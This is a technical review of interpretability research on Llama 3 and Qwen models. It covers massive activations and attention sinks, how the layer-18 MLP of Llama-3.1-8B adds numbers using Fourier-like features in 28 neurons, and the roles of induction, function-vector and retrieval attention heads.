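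Much of the remaining 46% would also occur without any preference for the first token. In a ten-token sentence, the first token would receive 29% on average even if every token spread its attention evenly, because early tokens have few others to attend to.

Findings also differ on where massive activations start in the Llama 3 family. Mao and colleagues place the start in the MLP of layer 1 in the DeepSeek model, while the ablation by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues shows that massive activations in Llama 3 8B depend on the MLP of layer 0. Both can be true if layer 0 turns the first token's vector towards the trigger direction and layer 1 amplifies it. The prompts also differed, because Mao and colleagues left out the special token that normally begins a Llama text. Shi and colleagues list layer 6 for Llama-3.1-8B and layer 7 for its Instruct version, probably counting from 1. Such a late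 start is hard to reconcile with the finding that the first token's vector is very long in almost all layers of Llama 3 8B.

### Models trained without massive activations

Sun and colleagues also tested whether a language model needs massive activations. They trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design or training at a time. The table shows each model's perplexity, share of heads with a sink and largest activation.

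| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each sublayer | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Same, but normalizing queries and keys instead of the attention input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Bounded function instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Learned gate for each attention channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
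| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The three changes to normalization shrank massive activations by 86% to 98% without worsening perplexity, and sinks remained common. In the last row, massive activations were ten times as large as usual and sinks were far less common. Massive activations are therefore one way to create a constant key, but a model can learn others. Massive activations also form without SwiGLU. The largest activation was 3,369 in a model with an older type of MLP and 637 in a model with only attention sublayers.

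The learned gate scales the output of attention up or down depending on the current token's vector, so a head can reduce its contribution without sending attention to the first token. When the gate was the same for all inputs, 42.2% of heads still had sinks, which supports the view that sinks turn a head off when its output wouldn't be useful. But the models were trained on much less text than Llama 3, and similar perplexity doesn't rule out differences on particular tasks.

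A new model can be trained to work without massive activations, but removing them from an existing model can sharply reduce its accuracy. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues set the largest coordinates of the first token's vector to zero before attention. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, fell from 86.7% to 29.1%, close to guessing. When they instead zeroed the coordinates with the largest normalization scales, accuracy rose slightly, to 87.5%, and the sinks became weaker but did not disappear. The trained weights apparently depend on the constant vector.

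## How the layer-18 MLP of Llama-3.1-8B adds numbers

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?". August is the eighth month, and they found that the MLP of layer 18 adds 6 and 8. Later layers then turn the sum, 14, into February.

The tests used three cyclic tasks (months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock) and plain sums such as "6+8=" with numbers from 1 to 100. The model answered 97.2% of the sums correctly. For offsets of up to one full cycle, it correctly answered 81.9% of the month questions, 91.8% of the weekday questions and 97.0% of the hour questions. For offsets between one and two cycles, accuracy fell to about half in all three tasks.

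Nepal and colleagues found that removing layer 15 or 18 of Llama-3.1-8B hurts its math performance the most. Patching at the last token suggests that attention in layer 15 copies the offset, "six", to that token, and that the month arrives there later, by layer 18, whose MLP combines the two.

### Learning which subspace to patch

Once the last token's vector contains both the month and the offset, patching the whole vector replaces both. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a small set of directions, a subspace, that contains only one of them. The researcher first writes down a hypothetical algorithm with named variables, here the input month, the offset and the output month.

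Take "two months after April" as the original prompt and "six months after October" as the counterfactual one. If a subspace contains the input month and nothing else, replacing that part of the original vector should make the model answer as if the question were "two months after October", so it should say December. The replacement is

$$h' = h_o + R\,(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o)$$

where $h_o$ and $h_c$ are the original and counterfactual vectors. The matrix $R$ has $k$ columns of length 1, all perpendicular to one another, which span the subspace. If $h_o$ is (1, 2, 3), $h_c$ is (4, 5, 6) and the subspace is the first coordinate, the result is (4, 2, 3). The directions that DAS finds usually mix many coordinates.

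Training adjusts $R$ by gradient descent until the patched model gives the answer the algorithm predicts, while the model's weights stay fixed. Feucht and colleagues trained on 3,584 pairs of prompts per task and tested on 512 others, using only prompts the model normally answers correctly. The subspaces had at most 8 of the 4,096 dimensions for months and weekdays, and at most 16 for hours and sums. The table shows how often the patched model gave the predicted answer at layer 18.

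| Task | Input, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Output, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the MLP, the score for replacing the input month drops by about 80 percentage points. The month is probably still in the residual stream, but the MLP has already added its result, and changing one input no longer changes that result. The two numbers in a plain sum were hard to separate even before the MLP, which suggests that earlier layers had begun to combine them.

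### Patching between sums and months

Feucht and colleagues trained DAS separately for each task, so the similar results could come from four different mechanisms in the same layer. To test for a shared mechanism, they ran the model on "6+8=" and took its vector after layer 18. They copied the part of that vector in the subspace spanned by both tasks' output directions into a question about months. If the layer represents the number 14 in both tasks, the model should answer February.

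The patched model gave the predicted month about as often as the unpatched model correctly answers comparable months questions. The success rate was at least 40% on each of the three cyclic tasks.

In the reverse patch, copying the vector from "six months after August" into an arbitrary sum should make the model answer 14. Across the months prompts, the model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month. Totals of 9 and 21 both correspond to September, but their patches produced different numbers. The vector after layer 18 therefore still represents the total before the model subtracts any multiple of 12.

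The patch also recovered correct totals from questions that the model gets wrong, such as "twenty months after October", where the total is 30. On such questions, 63% of the patches produced the right total, so in these cases the model added correctly but failed to convert the total to a month.

Weekdays fit less well, because they have no fixed numbering. Feucht and colleagues found that the patches worked as predicted only when they counted Monday as 5, but a later experiment worked best with Saturday as 0. They don't claim to understand how the model numbers the days.

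### Whether a learned subspace could fit any algorithm

DAS trains the subspace to produce the result that the researcher predicted. With enough freedom, this training could succeed even if the model did not work as predicted. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves an extreme version of this objection. DAS rotates the activation vector and then exchanges some of the rotated coordinates. If researchers may use any reversible function instead of a rotation, then under fairly weak assumptions they can align any algorithm with any network that gives the same outputs.

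Sutter and colleagues also showed that such functions can be learned in practice. Their task was to complete sentences about two people. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the right continuation is "Juana". They aligned a simple algorithm for this task with small language models whose weights were random. With a flexible non-linear function, patching produced the name the algorithm predicted 100% of the time, even though an untrained model can't solve the task.

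The proof doesn't apply to the linear subspaces that Feucht and colleagues used, and Sutter and colleagues say that allowing only linear functions avoids the problem. In Sutter and colleagues' tests, linear maps worked well only after the model had learned the task. But the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

Testing on new inputs can expose this kind of fitting, as it did when the flexible functions failed on names absent from their training data. The months test is a weaker check because most of its pairs are new combinations of prompts already used in training. The model answers only about 188 of the 288 months prompts correctly, and a random sample of 3,584 training pairs uses each of those about 38 times. An 8-dimensional months subspace also has 32,768 trainable parameters. The scores in the table are therefore not strong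 evidence on their own.

The patches between tasks are stronger evidence, because nobody trained the subspaces to make a months prompt produce "14". We would not expect that output from a subspace that had learned only the right month for each training pair.

### Numbers as angles on several circles

An angle of $360° \times n/T$ on a circle can represent the remainder of a number $n$ after division by a period $T$. With a period of 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 all have an angle of 144°. The sine and cosine of this angle are called Fourier features. Researchers had already found them in language models' representations of numbers, mostly with periods that suit the decimal system.

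Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain sums to predict both values,

$$\sin\left(\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\left(\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T}\right),$$

from the last token's vector, for every period from 1 to 150. The probes began to work around layer 15. They stood out at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. Longer periods also gave good results, but without sharp peaks, and the choice of 50 and 100 rests partly on earlier work and on how well they fit base 10.

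The prompt "four hours after 18:00" shows how these periods identify 22. The table gives the remainder and angle of 22 for each period. The last two columns compare 22 with another candidate by giving the cosine of the difference between their angles, which is 1 if the two numbers have the same remainder and −1 if they are on opposite sides of the circle.

| Period | Remainder of 22 | Angle of 22 | Match with 21 | Match with 42 |
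|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0° | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2 | 72° | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 2 | 36° | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 22 | 158.4° | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 100 | 22 | 79.2° | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Total | | | 3.06 | 3.50 |

The number 22 matches itself perfectly on every circle, for a total of 6. Periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 rule out its neighbours but can't distinguish 22 from 2, 42 or 62, which leave the same remainders. Adding a period of 50 separates all four, because their angles on that circle are 158.4°, 14.4°, 302.4° and 86.4°.

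The circle with period 100 could in principle distinguish all integers from 0 to 99 by itself, but adjacent integers are close together on it. For example, 21 and 22 are 3.6° apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.998, so a small error would be enough to confuse them. On the circle with period 2, they are 180° apart.

The six periods may also explain why some patched answers are 100 too high. All six divide 100 evenly, so 14 and 114 have the same angle on every circle. A model that solves plain sums up to 200 must distinguish them in some other way. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model leaves out the hundreds in the cyclic tasks because the totals there never reach 100.

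To test whether the model uses these angles, the researchers changed them. For "four months after March", where the total is 7, they set the angles after layer 18 to the angles for 6 and checked whether the answer changed from July to June. On average, this worked in all four tasks, although they had trained the probes only on plain sums.

Steering required making the features ten times as strong as normal, and results varied between prompts. It mostly failed on "three months after January" but worked for most targets on "seven months after January". At their normal strength, the features apparently don't fully determine what later layers do.

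### Why the layer doesn't use the circle of months

The model also has a circle with a period of 12. Earlier work found that language models arrange the months, like the days of the week, in a circle in activation space. For these questions, rotating around such a circle would produce the right month without a separate conversion. August would be at 8 × 30° = 240°, and adding six months, or 180°, would give 420°, which is the same angle as 60°, the position of February.

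Feucht and colleagues did find such circles in many layers at the token that names the month or day. At the last token, where the addition takes place, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer with probes until layers 22 to 25. Their probes covered only the five directions in which the activations vary most, so they could have missed a smaller circle at layer 18.

The patches are better evidence, because the model distinguishes totals of 9 and 21, which would be at the same point on a circle of months. Its errors also fit this explanation. It answered every months question correctly when the total was at most 12, but only 55.0% of those with a higher total. If the model used a rotation, "four months after November" would be no harder than "four months after January".

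### Selecting 28 neurons

The patches and probes show what the vector represents after layer 18. To find out how the weights produce it, Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons that write to the output subspace. For each of the MLP's 14,336 neurons, they measured how much of its down vector $d_i$ lies in the subspace:

$$\omega_i = \frac{\lVert R^\top d_i\rVert}{\lVert d_i\rVert}$$

A random direction would score about $\sqrt{16/4096}$, or 0.06, for the 16-dimensional subspace of plain sums. Only 28 neurons scored above 0.4, a threshold the researchers chose by eye. At the same threshold, 16 neurons qualified for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one of the hours neurons were among the 28.

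Neurons are a natural unit here because SiLU acts on each one separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is why circuits made of neuron activations can be much smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates.

Feucht and colleagues then ablated the neurons in several ways. The table shows the model's accuracy, with offsets of up to one cycle in the cyclic tasks.

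| Task | Normal | Only the 28 active | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% | 4.2% |

Setting the other 14,308 neurons to zero lowers accuracy on plain sums by only 8 percentage points. All other layers and the attention in layer 18 still run, so this doesn't mean that the 28 neurons are enough for addition. Accuracy without the 28 is 24.1%, far above chance, so some information about the total reaches the output by another route.

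The method probably missed some neurons with long periods. When only the 28 neurons were active, most of the additional errors were in sums of two large numbers, where a weak representation of the tens would matter most.

The objection about learned maps applies less to the ablations, because they don't insert anything from a trained subspace and the subspace only helped to choose the neurons. The ablations also affected questions with new wording. For example, zeroing the 28 neurons lowered accuracy on a rephrased weekday question from 95.2% to 50.0%.

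This account of what the MLP does with hours depends on how the question is worded. When the question was about the time of a flight, normal accuracy was only 39.5%. It fell to 23.0% without the 28 and to 20.3% with only the 28, so the rest of the MLP mattered at least as much as they did.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for the same mechanism in transcoders, which are sparse substitutes trained to imitate an MLP. In a transcoder with 131,072 features, they found 87 that write to the output subspace. Subtracting their contributions lowered accuracy on sums from 94.3% to 30.6%, compared with 23.6% when the 28 neurons were set to zero. Most of the 87 features closely matched one of the 28 neurons. Because they selected the features with the same subspace and threshold, their result confirms the role of the neurons but does not independently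 test the subspace.

The features fell into two groups, 63 that closely resemble a neuron and 24 that do so less closely. Removing only the 63 left accuracy at 75.2%, and removing only the 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the 24 are by-products of incomplete transcoder training. But if the 24 contributed nothing, removing all 87 should also have left accuracy near 75%. The two groups may partly compensate for each other, so removing one matters much more when the other is also missing.

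### How gate and up vectors combine the inputs

The 28 neurons form six separate groups, one for each period. A neuron in the period-10 group has an activation that repeats when the total increases by 10, and a down vector that points along the probes' period-10 directions. Neuron 8409 in this group responds the same way to 06:00 and 16:00. It also responds similarly to "seven hours after 06:00" and "seven months after June", since June is month 6.

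Adding angles requires multiplication, which a gated MLP can do. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the angles of the two inputs for some period, then

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

Every term on the right multiplies a value that depends on one input by a value that depends on the other. For 18 and 4 with a period of 5, the angles are 216° and 288°. The first line gives (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95) = −0.81, which is the cosine of 144°, the angle for a remainder of 2.

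A neuron can compute such a product if its gate vector responds to one input and its up vector to the other. SiLU suppresses negative gate values, but two neurons with opposite gate vectors can correct for this exactly, because $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) - \mathrm{SiLU}(-z) = z$. A gated MLP could therefore add angles precisely, though the real neurons follow this scheme only loosely.

In the cyclic tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons divide the inputs this way. The gate of neuron 8887, which belongs to the period-5 group, is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, such as 15:00. Its up value is active when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, as six and eleven do. The product of the gate and up values is therefore large only when both conditions hold, as in "six hours after 15:00".

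In the remaining neurons, the gate and up values each depend on both inputs. For plain sums, this is true of all 28 neurons, which fits the finding that the two numbers are hard to separate before the MLP.

The neurons in a group give the remainder only in combination. Each adds its own down vector, multiplied by its activation, and the direction of the sum represents the remainder. For "four hours after 18:00", the contributions of the period-5 neurons sum to a vector pointing towards 144°, and those of the period-10 neurons to one pointing towards 72°. As the starting hour changes, the sum for the six period-5 neurons rotates roughly as it should.

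The period-2 group has only two neurons. Neuron 10297 is active when an even and an odd number give an odd total, and neuron 1712 is active when two even numbers give an even total. Their down vectors are nearly parallel within the output subspace, with a cosine similarity of 0.997. But neuron 1712's activations are always negative, so the two neurons push the residual stream in opposite directions, which can't be seen from the down vectors alone.

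When Feucht and colleagues set just these two neurons to zero, probability moved from the right answer to neighbours of the wrong parity, for example from July to June or August. This happens because, without the period of 2, the gap between the totals for 22 and 21 in the angle table shrinks from 2.94 to 0.94.

### Heuristics, trigonometry and digits

Other researchers describe addition in language models quite differently. Nikankin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that models use a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each detect a pattern in the numbers and favour matching answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that models add numbers by combining angles.

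Both descriptions can apply to the same neurons. Neuron 1712 can be described by the rule "if both numbers are even, favour even answers", and it is also half of the period-2 circle. Neuron 8887 looks even more like a rule because its gate selects one remainder instead of varying smoothly with the angle.

The accounts conflict over whether these rules form a system. In layer 18 they seem to, because neurons with the same period together identify the correct remainder, and the same neurons are used for sums, months and hours. Unrelated rules wouldn't be expected to have either property. But this evidence covers only one MLP, and accuracy is still 24% without the 28 neurons, so there may be other rules elsewhere in the model.

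Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, studied sums with three-digit results in Llama 3 8B and seems to place the answer earlier. Copying the last token's whole vector from one sum to another never transferred the answer up to layer 15 and always did from layer 16 onwards. Yan calls this the result-writing boundary. Switching off all attention from layer 17 onwards hardly affected accuracy, while also switching it off in layer 16 reduced accuracy to almost zero. (The paper's text puts this second boundary one layer earlier than its table does.)

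These results leave open whether the model has finished adding by layer 16. A whole-vector patch would transfer the answer just as well if the vector contained only the two numbers and the layer-18 MLP then added them. The two papers differ on when the inputs arrive. Feucht and colleagues suspect that an attention head in layer 18 copies the weekday to the last token, whereas in Yan's sums attention has already moved the inputs there by that layer. This difference may come from the tasks.

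Yan also describes the result by its decimal digits. To change 423 into 453, Yan subtracts a direction for "tens digit 2" from the last token's vector and adds one for "tens digit 5". Directions learned from sums with one hundreds digit mostly failed on sums with another. They worked after a rotation fitted to align the two sets of directions, but random rotations didn't help.

Circles could explain part of this. On a circle with a period of 100, the steps from 2 to 3 and from 12 to 13 are equally long, but their directions differ by 36°. A direction that raises the ones digit must therefore rotate when the tens digit changes, and Yan found such rotations too. The same explanation fails for the hundreds digit, because adding 100 returns a number to the same point on all six circles. It would require longer periods, and Feucht and colleagues trained probes only for periods up to 150.

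### From 14 to February

Feucht and colleagues didn't analyse how later layers convert a total into a month, but the errors show that this is the weak step. Accuracy on months was 100% for totals up to 12, 68.1% for totals from 13 to 24 and 30.8% for higher totals, even though patching shows that the model had often computed the right total. The model is even worse at direct remainder questions such as "What is (6 + 8) mod 12?". It probably doesn't apply a general rule for remainders to the months, but these results don't show what it does instead.

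The experiments also covered only one model and only questions that count forwards, with totals of at most 200. Nobody has yet shown that "four months before July" uses the same 28 neurons, or that Qwen2.5-7B has a comparable group.

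## What the attention heads of a layer do

In Llama-3.1-8B, attention heads must copy 6 and 8 to the last token before 28 neurons in layer 18 can add them.

### Where a head attends and what it moves

Two matrix products describe a head. Leaving out word order for the moment, the score that position $t$ gives to an earlier token $j$ is

$$q_t^\top k_j = \hat x_t^\top W_{QK}\,\hat x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = (W_Q^{h})^\top W_K^{g}$$

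and the head adds the following vector to the residual stream:

$$o_t = \sum_{j\le t} a_{tj}\, W_{OV}\,\hat x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O^{h}\, W_V^{g}$$

Elhage and colleagues call the first product the query-key (QK) circuit and the second the output-value (OV) circuit. In Llama 3 8B both are 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, but each reduces a token's vector to 128 numbers, so it responds to at most 128 directions in that vector and ignores the rest. If $W_{OV}$ turns the representation of "Paris" into one that raises the logit of "France", the head raises "France" whenever it attends to "Paris", regardless of why it attends there.

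The rotations that encode word order change the first product. The score contains $(W_Q^{h})^\top R_{j-t}\, W_K^{g}$, so a head in Llama 3 or Qwen2.5 has a different query-key matrix for every distance between two tokens. The product without the rotation is exact only when a token attends to itself. The output-value matrix stays the same because the models rotate only queries and keys.

These rotations allow a head to select a token by its position. Each of the 64 coordinate pairs contributes $c_i\cos(\theta_i\delta - \varphi_i)$ to the score, where $\delta$ is the number of tokens back, and the query and key determine $c_i$ and $\varphi_i$. If $\varphi_i = \theta_i$ in every pair, all contributions peak at the previous token. The fastest pair in Llama 3 turns by one radian per token, so its contribution is back at 96% of its maximum seven tokens back. The next pair turns by 0.81 radians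 per token, and its contribution there is only 17% of its maximum, so the two pairs together separate the previous token from the one seven back better than the fastest pair alone.

Sharing key-value heads limits the information a layer can move between tokens. A Llama 3 8B layer has 8 key-value heads that read 128 directions each, so it reads at most 1,024 of the 4,096 directions in an earlier token's vector. In Qwen2.5-7B, the limit is 512 of 3,584. The layer can't move information that lies entirely outside these directions.

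Qwen2.5's biases add a term to the score, $b_Q^\top R_{j-t}\, b_K$, which depends only on the distance between the two tokens. This term can raise the previous token's score regardless of what the two tokens are. Llama 3 has no such biases, so the same effect has to come from components that most tokens' vectors share.

### Why induction takes two layers

Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. An induction head raises the probability that "Potter" follows. More generally, it continues the pattern "A B … A" with B, in two steps:

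1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at "Potter" attends to "Harry" and adds a transformed copy of it to the vector at "Potter".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Harry" produces a query that matches this copy. It attends to "Potter", and its output-value matrix raises the logit of "Potter".

Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the vectors of the two tokens and $P$ the output-value matrix of the previous-token head. If we ignore normalization, rotations and MLPs, the induction head's score for B is

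$$e_A^\top W_{QK}\,(e_B + P e_A) = e_A^\top W_{QK}\, e_B + e_A^\top W_{QK} P\, e_A$$

Only the last term depends on which token came before B. Without it, the second "Harry" would give "Potter" the same score in "Harry Potter" as in "Beatrix Potter". Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers. Layer 0 of Llama 3 or Qwen2.5 can't contain one either, because its keys depend only on the current token.

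Neither layer's weights fully describe the operation. The earlier layer has a head that copies the previous token, but its weights don't show how the copy is used, and the later layer has a head that matches on a feature another head created. The matrix that detects the match, $W_{QK}P$, combines weights from both layers.

More abstract forms of induction also use heads in more than one layer. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as "1+1=3", so the model has to copy a rule instead of a token. In Llama 2 7B, the circuit's previous-token heads are in layers 27 to 30 and its function-induction heads are in layers 29 to 31. The study also traced a circuit in Llama 3 8B.

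### Induction heads and function-vector heads

To find induction heads, researchers usually repeat a sequence of random tokens. In the second copy, they measure how much attention each head gives to the token that followed the current one in the first copy. The scores vary continuously, so the number of induction heads depends on the cut-off. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) takes the top 2%, whatever their scores, which would give 20 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B and 16 of the 784 in Qwen2.5-7B. Most induction heads in that study were in early-middle layers.

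Ablation shows that small models depend on induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the outputs of all induction heads to zero while the models predicted artificial token sequences. Performance fell to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing an equal number of other heads had little effect.

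Function-vector heads carry information about the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, scored every head in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B by activation patching. A clean prompt might be "hot → cold, big → small, clean →". In the corrupted version, "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →", the examples no longer share a rule. The researchers copied a head's average output on clean prompts into the corrupted run. The head's score was the average increase in the probability of the right answer, which is "dirty" in this example.

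Most heads scored close to zero, and only a few had a measurable effect. Steering worked best with the output of the top-ranked head alone in Llama 3.1 8B and with the summed outputs of the top three in Qwen2.5-7B. Function-vector heads tend to be in slightly deeper layers than induction heads. In Llama 2 7B, the ten strongest function-vector heads are in layers 9 to 16.

Ablating function-vector heads harms learning from examples more than ablating induction heads does, according to *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*. When ablating one type, the study left out heads that ranked in the top 2% for the other, because function-vector heads also have fairly high induction scores. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same on tasks with a few examples. But on ordinary prediction, in two models built by adding or reusing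 layers, the damage from ablating induction heads grew over a 4,096-token text and eventually exceeded that from ablating function-vector heads.

Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors for the same task were nearly perpendicular when the prompts had different formats, which suggests that these heads don't represent a task in the abstract. In Llama 3.1 70B, adding the vector from English examples of opposites raised the probability of "sweet" as the answer to "salty" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French examples raised the probability of pieces of French words, and the vector from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

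Opiełka and colleagues also ranked heads by how similar their outputs were for the same concept in different formats. In both of the smaller models, none of the top five heads on this list were among the top five function-vector heads. Patching didn't identify the format-independent heads as causes of the answer, so they contain a more general representation of the task, but the model apparently doesn't need it to answer. The lists overlap more further down, where the top 100 share 28 heads in Llama 3.1 8B and 39 in Qwen2.5-7B, about three times as many as expected by chance.

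### Retrieval heads

Retrieval heads copy information from a long text into the answer. The standard test hides a sentence (the needle) in thousands of words of unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model about it. A head retrieves a token of the needle if it gives that token its highest attention weight and the model generates the same token next. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) defines a head's score as the share of the needle's tokens that it retrieves, averaged over the tests. *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs* (2025) uses a cut-off of 0.5 to identify retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

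Averages hide how much the active heads change from one token to the next. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, counted the heads that met the criteria at each step:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the model | 1,024 | 1,152 |
| Heads retrieving at an average step | 13.0 | 20.2 |
| Heads that retrieved at least once | 238 | 415 |
| Overlap between consecutive steps | 0.28 | 0.37 |

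The overlap is the number of heads active at both steps divided by the number active at either. If two steps have 13 active heads each, an overlap of 0.28 means they share about 6.

Lin and colleagues then masked the heads that were retrieving at each step and reran the model's prediction of the token. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 100% to zero by the time they had masked 20 such heads. Masking the same number of heads from a fixed list of the best retrievers reduced accuracy much less. The first method has an advantage in this comparison because its heads are picked based on which ones attend to the token about to be generated.

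Lin and colleagues' figures for Llama-3.1-8B suggest that the active heads rotate within a somewhat larger fixed pool, although they conclude the opposite. The overlap between the 13 active heads and the 100 best retrievers was 0.124 out of a possible 0.13, so about 95% of the active heads came from those 100. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) likewise found that heads' retrieval scores in two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models were highly consistent from one document to another. High scores occurred almost exclusively in the second half of the layers. A head's average role can therefore be stable even if the head is active at only some tokens.

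The choice of score also changes which heads count as retrieval heads. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by their attention from the question to the relevant text. Only 8 of its top 32 heads were among the top 32 by the original score. Removing the new 32 made the model fail the needle test almost completely, a much larger drop than removing the original 32 caused.

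### How many heads have no label

These three labels leave most heads of Llama 3.1 8B unexplained. If we count all 238 heads that ever retrieved a token, plus the top 2% for induction and the top 2% for function vectors, at most 278 of the 1,024 heads have a label, so at least 73% have none. If we count only the top 32 retrieval heads, at least 93% have no label. A labelled head may also do other things on other text.

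Few studies examine a single layer head by head. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* removed individual heads from layers 8 and 10 of the original LLaMA 7B and tested how well the model could look up values in a list. Removing some heads in layer 8 lowered accuracy by up to 5 percentage points, and the effects in layer 10 were smaller. A head that made no difference on this task could still matter on another, so the test doesn't show what the layer's remaining heads do.

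### High attention, small contribution

An attention weight measures how strongly a head draws on a token, but not what the head adds to the residual stream. In the extreme case, a head that attends mostly to an attention sink adds almost nothing. The retrieval criteria above also assume that the head copies the token it attends to, but the model often has to infer an answer instead. For example, it might have to use the fact that Yuki lives next to a landmark to answer a question about who has been to the landmark's city.

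Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, score a head by its direct effect on the logit of the right answer $y$:

$$\phi_{tj} = u_y^\top\,(a_{tj}\, W_O^{h} v_j)$$

Here $u_y$ is the row of the output table for $y$. In the paper's illustration, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30, but its output is perpendicular to the direction for "Yuki", so its score is about 0. Another head gives the same words a weight of 0.08 but scores 1.3. A head's final score is its contribution from the relevant passage minus its contribution from an equal length of other text.

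In Qwen3-8B, disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads lowered ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the right answer, from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling the top 50 heads by the older criteria left ROUGE-L at 0.292 or higher. Recall of facts and simple arithmetic stayed normal without the highest-scoring heads, so those heads aren't equally important for every task.

Part of the improvement comes from comparing the relevant passage with the rest of the text. When Gema and colleagues kept this comparison but replaced $\phi$ with attention weights, disabling the top 50 heads still lowered quality to 0.148. In Gemma-3-27B, the version with attention weights found more important heads than the version with $\phi$. The new score counts only a head's direct effect on the logits, so a head that brings a number to the layer-18 MLP could score close to zero even though the sum depends on it.

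### Sound and faulty heads on the same prediction

Several heads can contribute to one prediction and promote different answers. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied how models close parentheses in program code. After "print(str(str(123", the right continuation is ")))", which is a single token in all the tested models. The task had four versions, which required one, two, three or four closing parentheses. The researchers multiplied each head's output by the output table and counted the head as correct if it gave the right token a higher logit than the closing tokens for the other three versions. The table shows how many heads were correct at least 70% of the time on exactly one, two, three or all four versions.

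| Model | Heads | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 144 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 384 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 720 | 18 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 38 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 1,024 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 1,024 | 23 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Rai and colleagues call a mechanism sound if it works on more than one version, and faulty if it is less reliable and promotes wrong tokens. Many of the heads in the "One" column may not count parentheses, because a head that promotes "))" on every prompt is always right when two are needed and wrong on the other three versions.

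The exception is head 0 in layer 30 of CodeLlama-7b, which was right almost every time on all four versions. The full model averaged 96%. The comparison somewhat favors the head, because it had to choose among only four tokens. Still, the head's output contained the right answer in some cases where the full model was wrong. The head attended mainly to the name of the first function whose parenthesis was still open. Heads that worked on only one version spread their attention over many tokens.

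Neurons are noisy in a similar way. Neuron 11 in layer 19 of CodeLlama-7b has a negative activation when one parenthesis is needed and a positive one when four are needed. It promotes the right token in both cases, but when it promotes "))))" it also promotes ")))".

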